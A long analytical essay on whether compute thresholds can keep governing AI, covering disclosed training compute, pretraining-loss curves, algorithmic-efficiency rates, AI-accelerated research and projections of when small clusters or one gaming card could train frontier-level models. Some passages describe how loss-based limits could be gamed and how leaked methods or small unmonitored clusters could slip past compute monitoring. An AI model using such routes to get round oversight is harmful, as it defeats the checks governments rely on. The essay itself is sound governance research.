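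According to the essay, the compute count is still useful for choosing which models to examine. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before a run begins, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and the most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers that spend the most. A high count is therefore a good reason to test a model. But regulators can infer little about a model's abilities from a low count unless they also know whether the model learned from a stronger one, how much reasoning training it had and how long it will run on each task.

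## What AI developers and outside evaluators have disclosed

The leading American developers know how much compute their models took to train, but they seldom publish it. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who had worked on the 2020 paper behind the 6ND rule, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. McCandlish added that better algorithms explained much of the recent improvement, and later clarified that the compute figure includes post-training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

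Less than 10²⁶ FLOP is a small amount of training compute for a leading model in 2026. If a Claude model advanced the frontier with that little, it beat Grok 4, released the year before, with under a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute. Some of that gap comes from xAI's inefficiency.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, and "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov wrote that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov guessed that the models below that threshold were Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. If so, McCandlish's statement may leave out the models a regulator would most want to know about.

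McCandlish didn't explain the accounting either, so outsiders can't tell whether the figure includes training any teacher model or generating synthetic data.

The disclosure seemed to backslashN like very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithms because governments would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN suspected that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough, or might be already. The disclosed figure doesn't support that suspicion, because using 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s. But a law that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, and Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵.

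### Two earlier clues

McCandlish gave no annual rate. In a January 2025 essay about export controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had guessed that it was about 4 times a year, close to the standard figure of 3. He thought progress had sped up since Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 1.7, but showed no data. His guess is nearly two years old, so it can't reflect whatever Anthropic has learned since.

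Epoch AI estimated later in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released about five months earlier. Epoch AI attributed the drop to OpenAI getting more from extra post-training on a smaller model than it could from another huge pretraining run. It expected the drop to be temporary, because OpenAI would soon have more chips and would want to scale up again. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, so this is an outside estimate, but it is still a good reason not to assume that the newest leading model came from the largest run.

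### What pretraining loss measures

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic responded with its own curve on 4 December. Companies rarely share such data, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that it shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

To measure the loss, a developer takes text that the model didn't see in training and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the developer records the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

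loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37 and 40 per cent. A more recent model had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to 47 per cent.

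Pachocki reports that the model with a loss of 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, even though these differences in loss look small. The argument for tracking loss is that most of modern AI's abilities come from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Kaplan (2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

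### A sudden bend in OpenAI's curve

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell slowly for more than three years and then quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

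GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, but its pretraining loss was little better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes this as evidence that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining loss began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3.

Some of this shape could come from how OpenAI took the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the published figures correct for this. A tokeniser that cuts text into fewer, longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide real progress in the flat part. The test text is also a small sample from OpenAI's own code. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, suspects that the shape is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI may also have put more code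 into its training mix, which would improve predictions of code more than of anything else.

Broad measures of capability don't show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss doesn't imply a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress.

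Anthropic's loss also falls over time. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Loss also doesn't capture gains from later training, as with GPT-4o and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to oaoage.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75). The estimate was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. Ivanov isn't sure that closed models behave similarly, but if they do, about half of recent progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss.

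### Larger runs or better methods?

Neither company published the training compute behind each point on its curve. This is the biggest gap, because both more compute and better methods lower loss. Suppose a new model reaches a loss that would have required 100 times last year's compute with last year's methods. The developer may have used 100 times as much compute with no improvement in methods, or 10 times as much with methods that cut the compute needed by a factor of 10. OpenAI's curve would look the same in both cases. Raschka would love to see the losses plotted against training FLOP, which would do much to separate the two effects.

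Public information about OpenAI suggests that both contributed. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, roughly when the curve bends, it had a new model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up and then trained a few progressively larger models on chips it already had. The timing is consistent with this, since GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months.

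gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, only that other explanations should have to beat it. That seems fair. If it is right, the flat part of the curve makes OpenAI's progress in methods look too slow and the steep part makes it look too fast. Over the whole period from GPT-4 to late 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the earlier slope and a quarter of the later one. A regulator who projected the steep part forward would be counting two years of delayed research as the normal pace.

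McCandlish's figure makes Anthropic's curve slightly easier to interpret. If Anthropic's loss kept falling while most of its models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, better methods or data probably caused much of the decline. But nobody outside the company can match the losses to the FLOP counts model by model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how a developer divides its compute between different uses. Those percentages would be useful, but outsiders could not convert them to FLOP counts without knowing the developer's total compute.

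Loss would also become less trustworthy if governments or companies based limits on it, as Pachocki proposes. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its measured loss would be infinite. Auditors would easily catch that trick but could miss a subtler one. A limit would also leave companies free to discover better methods without using them in large runs. If someone then leaked or stole those methods, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall abruptly, with no earlier sign in the published losses.

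### Is AI speeding up the research?

AI now does a good deal of the work of developing new AI. If this helps researchers find better methods faster, every estimate of annual efficiency gains based on past data could be too low. Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic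 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Scores on the main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

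Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This matters for efficiency because a modest change in the pace of capability can imply a large change in the annual efficiency factor. If training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold. For capability to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow by 12², or 144-fold, a year. If training compute still grew only 4-fold, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold. For capability to rise 1.4 times as fast, efficiency would have to grow about 8-fold.

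METR did not make this calculation, which assumes that multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds the same amount to the index. Training aimed at the benchmarks would also inflate the result. Still, the gap between 8 and 36 is large. A run that now needs 29,000 H100s would need about 3,600 a year later with an 8-fold reduction and about 800 with a 36-fold one, at least for a developer with Anthropic's methods. Other developers wouldn't get the same reduction until those methods spread.

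METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Mythos was Anthropic's most capable model when it appeared in spring 2026. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in the model to human research rather than help from AI, but wouldn't describe the advance publicly because the details were commercially sensitive.

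Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclosed the redactions. But readers have to trust its judgement on how much of the improvement came from needing less compute, which is the most important point here. If the evidence would help competitors, that is a small sign that the methods are valuable and have not yet spread.

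Anthropic had been more cautious in August. Its public risk report said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

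Anthropic has also begun to publish a measure of how much of its AI research is done by AI. This share is hard to turn into a rate of progress. If agents could instantly finish half of a company's research work, people would still have to do the other half, so the research would go at most twice as fast, and less than that if people had to check the agents' work. The share also doesn't measure how much compute the resulting methods save.

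### How a company might calculate a year's gain

Leading companies are sometimes rumoured to improve their efficiency 10-fold a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to explain how they probably arrive at such figures. In the example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and its best 2026 model with better algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then uses the scaling curve for its 2025 algorithms to estimate how much compute those algorithms would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP, the efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3-fold.

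That figure partly depends on the larger run, because scale-dependent methods save more compute in larger runs. To remove this effect, the company could train a model with its 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. That model would be worse than the real 2026 model. If the 2025 algorithms could match it with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at fixed compute would be a factor of 2.5.

Monitoring requires a third calculation, of the minimum compute the 2026 algorithms need to match the 2025 model. If the new methods have less of an advantage at lower levels of performance, the saving would be somewhat less than 2.5. A company could therefore honestly report a gain of 3.3 while the compute needed to reproduce its old model fell by a smaller factor.

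Davidson's own concern is whether AI could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving AI methods faster and faster without more chips. Many models of this depend on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next, but if it is below 1, progress slows because new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The number of chips would hardly change during such an explosion, so the relevant gain is the one at fixed compute. In Davidson's example, going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9.

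Davidson still thinks the correction is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. If compute triples over a year, it grows by only about a third in three months, so the larger run inflates each measurement less. This is plausible but rests on a guess about what companies do internally. The correction would be much larger for the historical estimates that compare modern transformers with LSTMs, because compute grew far more between those measurements.

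Ho, of Epoch AI, expects compute to limit automated research for a more basic reason. An AI system could think of a thousand new training methods, but it would need chips to test each one. Small tests use few chips, but they can miss a method whose advantage appears only in large runs. Adding more AI researchers would then produce more untested ideas. Davidson's correction to the measured rate doesn't remove this limit, because a company could measure its past gains perfectly and still run short of compute for experiments.

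METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, which counts somewhat against Ho's view in the short term. But Anthropic has a very large supply of chips for experiments, and a small group running the same AI researchers on a few hundred chips would reach Ho's limit much sooner. The group would then probably have to wait for better methods to leak or for a large developer to publish them.

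Davidson wants companies to retrain models with new algorithms at the previous year's scale and publish the results. If they repeated the test at even smaller scales, governments could see directly how much of each year's progress is available to someone with few chips.

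## Projections for small clusters and consumer hardware

How soon a few chips could train a model equal to one of today's best depends on how much compute such a model needs now, how much the chips can supply, and how fast the requirement falls. Outsiders can estimate the first two to within about a factor of ten, but the rate of decline is much harder to estimate.

### The measured rates together

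The Epoch AI newsletter essay by Anson Ho collects many of the published estimates. One comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic estimates a factor of 3 per year from post-training alone, but calls the estimate informal and gives no reasoning for it.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period and scale | Annual efficiency factor |
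|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet at recognising images | 2012–2019, small image models | 1.7 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Compute to predict fixed text equally well | 2012–2023, mostly under 10²² FLOP | 3 (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmark study | Compute to match a combined benchmark score | Leading models up to 2025 | 6 (2 to 50 in Ho's essay) |
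| Whitfill and colleagues | Efficiency implied by the length of tasks AI can do | Leading models up to 2025 | 3.5 (1.9 to 37) |
| GPT-3 against gpt-oss-20b | MMLU scores at equal compute | 2020–2025, 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 to 5 |
| Scher | Least compute used to reach a test score | 2023–2025, mixed sizes | Median 16; forecast 20 (2 to 200) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | Old and new designs retrained | 2012–2023, 10²³ FLOP | 2.1 to 2.2 |
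| Gundlach, small runs | The same experiments | 2012–2023, 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.6 |
| Patel and Han | Old and new recipes and data retrained | 2019–2025, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6 |
| Anthropic's policy | Post-training only | Not stated | 3 |
| Ho's overall guess | All training compute | Recent models | 10 (2 to 50) |

Scale accounts for some of the spread, since the same experiments give 1.6 for small runs and about 2.2 for large ones. The test matters too, because better data and targeted training raise benchmark scores more than they improve predictions of fixed text. Scher's rates are the highest because his method follows the most efficient developer at each moment and sometimes starts from an inefficient run.

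Post-training may explain much of the difference between the standard figure of 3 times a year and Ho's 10. His essay also lists a 2023 study led by Tom Davidson, which found that a single post-training method usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. If pretraining and post-training each became three times as efficient every year, and the gains multiplied, overall efficiency would rise ninefold a year, though Ho doesn't derive his guess this way.

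Ho also has doubts about such a high rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a factor of 10 a year implies a millionfold gain between two models whose designs don't look very different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent methods both help explain this gain, but he isn't sure they account for all of it.

Rates well above 10 probably include one-off savings from matching the results of wasteful runs, so they are unreliable for projections more than a year or two ahead.

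### Sixteen data-centre chips and one gaming card

Suppose a model as good as today's best takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The largest runs have probably passed that figure, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below it. If the requirement starts at C₀ and a group's chips can supply S in a year, the wait until a one-year run is enough is:

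t = ln(C₀ / S) / ln g

Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, they supply about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so the requirement has to fall 500-fold before they could complete the training in that time. A top gaming card might sustain 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so for a single card the requirement would have to fall about 32,000-fold. If the requirement falls tenfold each year (g = 10), it will come within the cluster's reach in ln 500 / ln 10, or 2.7 years.

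The group could also replace its chips as better ones come out. Epoch AI's figure for data-centre chips is a 1.49-fold rise in performance per dollar each year. If that continues, and gaming cards keep pace, a group with a fixed hardware budget waits less:

| Annual efficiency factor | 16 H100s | Same budget, newer chips | One gaming card | Same budget, newer card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 7.9 years | 5.2 years | 13 years | 8.7 years |
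| 3 | 5.7 years | 4.2 years | 9.4 years | 6.9 years |
| 10 | 2.7 years | 2.3 years | 4.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 20 | 2.1 years | 1.8 years | 3.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 60 | 1.5 years | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 2.3 years |

Newer chips save the cluster nearly three years if methods improve slowly, and less than two months if they improve 60-fold a year. If the limit on unmonitored clusters were set in H100-equivalents, anyone who complied would lose this advantage.

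These figures don't include the year the run itself takes, so the finished model arrives later. A group in a hurry might finish sooner by starting later and training for less time. Each extra day of waiting shortens a run of L years by L × ln g days, so waiting brings the finish date forward only while L is greater than 1/ln g. That threshold is about 11 months if g is 3 and 5 months if g is 10.

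The projected dates depend less on the starting requirement than on how fast it falls. If the target took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the estimate for Grok 4, the wait would grow by 1.5 years with the requirement falling by a factor of 3 a year, and by 0.7 years with it falling by a factor of 10. Across Ho's 80 per cent interval for that annual factor, 2 to 50, the wait ranges from 1.6 to 9 years for the cluster and from 2.6 to 15 years for the gaming card.

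The requirement may well fall quickly at first and then more slowly. If competitors cut it 20-fold in the first year, mostly by avoiding waste, and threefold in each later year, training would become feasible on the cluster after 3.9 years and on the card after 7.7.

A cluster of 16 H100s can already train a useful model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about 210,000 H100-hours to train, which would take such a cluster 18 months and a single gaming card about 95 years. The H100-hour figure excludes the compute for any larger models that OpenAI used to produce training data. In data that Epoch AI collected, gpt-oss-20b scores 62 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 31 per cent for the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

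### Why these dates are not forecasts

If better methods save less computing power in small runs than in large ones, each further tenfold reduction will take longer than the one before. Progress may also be uneven. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of design, so a projection based on the correct average rate could still be wrong by years.

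Some methods also work only on a capable model. Ho suggests that training on human feedback and reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If a group tries to shrink a frontier model to fit on one graphics card, its post-training could stop working below some size.

Memory is a more concrete obstacle. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chip has to store the parameter, a more precise copy of it, the direction in which to change it and two running averages that the optimiser uses. An RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, enough to train about 2 billion parameters if it held nothing else. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a year of the card's compute would be best used on a model of about 5 billion parameters. The owner would have to train a smaller model or keep some of the stored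 values in the computer's slower main memory.

Memory limits the cluster less. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters, while the best size for a year of their compute is about 41 billion under the Chinchilla rule. But neither machine could train one of the top open models in the usual way, since the weights alone take up about a terabyte.

To train a frontier-level model on a gaming card, developers would therefore have to make it much smaller as well as reduce the computing power needed to train it. Much smaller models can now outperform older, larger ones, at least on science questions. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, a Korean model from March 2025, at 7.8 billion. The smaller model scores twice as high on GPQA Diamond, though small models tend to be worse at recalling obscure facts.

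Buying more gaming cards adds less training capacity than their combined computing power would suggest, because chips that train one model together have to exchange large amounts of data at nearly every step, and gaming cards lack the fast links that connect H100s. Researchers are working on training methods that exchange less data, and Barnett counts progress on them among the main developments that could let someone train a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters.

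The group also needs compute for experiments. A year-long run that uses every chip leaves none for testing whether the training recipe works. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A group could copy a published recipe, but the best recipes may stay secret. It would also need good data, some of which now comes from stronger models that might not exist under an international halt.

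A halt might slow efficiency progress, though perhaps not by much. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Researchers could have developed half of them with only eight H100s, or with no more total compute than GPT-2's training used. Among innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, so a fixed cap would block more of them over time.

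AI could instead make the trend faster. Scher and Thiergart point out that efficiency progress comes largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulates whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or human researchers. It kept accelerating in 49 per cent of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. A high rate of progress now therefore makes an even higher rate later more likely, which widens the range of possible dates. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it may overstate how easily research could accelerate.

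### Is there a floor?

Nobody knows the minimum compute needed to produce a generally capable AI. Researchers often use the human brain as a reference point, because it shows that the amount of computation it performs is enough for general intelligence.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating that power. The method he trusts most starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells. Each cell fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain with the right software, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

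Scientists are far from agreeing on how much computing power the brain has. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* found published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP per second. The highest estimates tend to come from attempts to copy the brain's workings in detail, which may be unnecessary for matching its abilities.

These figures are for running a brain, not for training an AI. In a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world, Ajeya Cotra considered the possibility that training such an AI takes as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32. That is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's forecast gives about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would require a brain to do a thousand times more computation per second than Carlsmith's central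 estimate.

Sixteen H100s would supply 10²⁴ FLOP in about five years, and one gaming card would take more than 300 years. But 10²⁴ FLOP isn't a minimum. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough, though someone might build another bridge with far fewer.

The figure may also be far too low for any method people actually find. Cotra gave this "lifetime anchor" only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast. People's inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and if so little compute were enough, someone should probably have succeeded already. A newborn's brain is also the product of a long evolutionary search, which Cotra estimates took about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. The brain therefore gives no good reason to expect the compute requirement to stop falling before a small cluster can meet it, but it doesn't show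 that the requirement will fall that far.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects the compute needed to train dangerous AI to fall much further. He believes that today's language models will never become as generally capable as people, but that another kind of learning algorithm will. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning system. Its design has to fit in the genome, yet people have used it to learn farming, science and engineering. Nobody yet knows how it works, so Byrnes infers that researchers have at least one very powerful algorithm left to discover. The transformer and the LSTM already differ in how much they gain from compute, and he sees no reason why a more radically different algorithm should follow today's scaling curves.

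Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this kind would need only about one gaming card, even for training from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. Training PaLM, a Google model from that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A card that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would complete a thousandth of that in nine or ten months.

Spread over 32 years, this figure comes to 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which is below Carlsmith's range for the brain. Either the brain does less computation than Carlsmith thinks, or the new AI would have to learn from much less experience than a person does. Byrnes defends his estimate in an earlier essay.

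Byrnes argues that companies could have missed such a profitable algorithm, because important ideas can be simple in hindsight and still take decades to find. He thinks this happened with the mathematics of cause and effect. He also doubts a second objection, that language models will discover the algorithm themselves, and thinks the world would face much the same danger afterwards if they did.

The record so far is modest evidence against Byrnes. Alexander (2026) reviews Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and finds that no change of this kind has happened and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. Reasoning models changed one of those trends in 2024 but did not replace the basic approach. Byrnes gives a rough range of 5 to 25 years for AI that matches people, so a few years without such a change don't refute him. If he is right, tens of thousands of people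 and organisations could eventually train such an AI, and the rates measured on language models would give no warning of it.

### Running a model at home

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. This was still the newest such estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in late November 2026, so the lag could have changed since. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in practical use somewhat longer.

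An updated version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in July 2025, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 about eight months earlier. GPT-5 came out the week after the Qwen update and scored 69, so someone using a consumer graphics card was still well behind the newest models.

The same card could not have trained the model it was running. Training the original version of Qwen3-30B-A3B used about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take a gaming card roughly 250 years. The measured lag of under a year is for running a model, so it is not evidence that home training is a year away.

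Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October it put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. The leading open model on that measure, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

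Sixteen H100s can hold the weights of a one-terabyte model in memory, so a group could today run one of the best open models on a cluster that may take years to train an equivalent. If the danger comes from using a model rather than building a better one, when someone releases or steals the weights may matter much more than when training one takes little compute.

### How earlier projections have fared

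A wrong efficiency rate can badly distort an otherwise careful projection, as it did in Cotra's forecast. She assumed that methods would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, based mainly on Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study, and acknowledged spending less time on this assumption than on the rest of her model. Alexander compares her rate with the standard estimate of 200 per cent a year, or a factor of 3. Her low rate, together with smaller errors about spending and hardware, helped push her median date for transformative AI out to about 2050. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need nearly 24 years to close the 500-fold gap, compared with 5.7 years at a factor of 3.

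*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, bears more directly on small developers. It projected that the cost of training a model of fixed ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or a factor of 4 a year. The projection combined efficiency that doubles every eight or nine months, a factor of about 2.7 a year, with cheaper hardware, which must supply the remaining 1.5. Epoch AI later measured almost the same hardware factor, 1.49.

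Costs seem to have fallen at least that fast so far. At 4 times a year, the cost of matching GPT-4 should have fallen about 28-fold between its release in March 2023 and the release of gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, training gpt-oss-20b cost about $420,000. Twenty-eight times that is about $12 million, and CNAS estimated that the final training runs of GPT-4's generation cost tens of millions. But the comparison leaves out the cost of any teacher models, and a small model that beats GPT-4 on science questions may not match it at everything. If Ho's factor of 10 is right and hardware keeps improving at its recent rate, the five-year fall would be more than 700,000-fold rather than 1,000-fold.

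CNAS also projected that developers cut off from better chips could match former frontier models only two to three years late, if improved methods remained widely available. It assumed that American export controls would work as well as possible and that using older chips would make training about ten times more expensive by 2027. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The controls have not worked perfectly, and Chinese developers may have learned from American models' outputs, so this gap is not a clean test of the projection. Still, it suggests that a government planning around a two-year delay would have had much less time than it expected.

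## Whether a falling cost matters if the largest developers stay ahead

By the time a small group can train a model as good as today's best, the largest developers will probably have much better ones. That could make the falling cost of training less worrying, because those developers could use their stronger models to protect everyone else.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) model how cheaper training affects large and small developers. They measure cost in dollars, so their "compute efficiency" includes cheaper chips as well as better methods. When it improves, more people can afford to train a model to a given level of capability, which they call the access effect. Each developer can also train a better model on the same budget, which they call the performance effect.

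### Two budgets, 1,000 times apart

Suppose a large developer can spend $1 billion on a training run and a small one can spend $1 million. Also suppose that reaching some dangerous capability, X, costs $1 billion today. If the compute needed for X falls threefold a year and chips keep improving at their recent rate, the cost of X falls about 4.5-fold a year.

| Years from now | Cost of reaching X | What the large budget buys, at today's cost | What the small budget buys, at today's cost |
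|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 million |
| 1 | $220 million | $4.5 billion | $4.5 million |
| 2 | $49 million | $20 billion | $20 million |
| 3 | $11 million | $91 billion | $91 million |
| 4 | $2.4 million | $410 billion | $410 million |
| 4.6 | $1 million | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

The small developer can afford X after about 4.6 years (ln 1,000 / ln 4.5). By then the large developer can do a training run that would cost $1 trillion today, so it is still 1,000 times ahead.

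Capability scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so a constant ratio between two developers' compute means a roughly constant gap in ability. Using the *Rosetta Stone* study's average estimate of compute's effect on the score, a 1,000-fold ratio gives a gap of 0.168 × ln 1,000, or 1.16 points. This is slightly more than the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others can reproduce a new capability the "critical period". In the example, it lasts 4.6 years, or 2.6 if methods improve tenfold a year. The large developer can't lengthen it by spending more. If it doubled its budget every year, it would be 24,000 times ahead after 4.6 years, but the small developer would still reach the capability on the same day.

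A large developer could lengthen the time before a small one catches up by keeping its methods secret. The model assumes that better methods benefit everyone equally, which is doubtful because large developers make private discoveries and some methods save less compute in small runs. If the small developer's methods were one-tenth as efficient, it would have to wait another year and a half.

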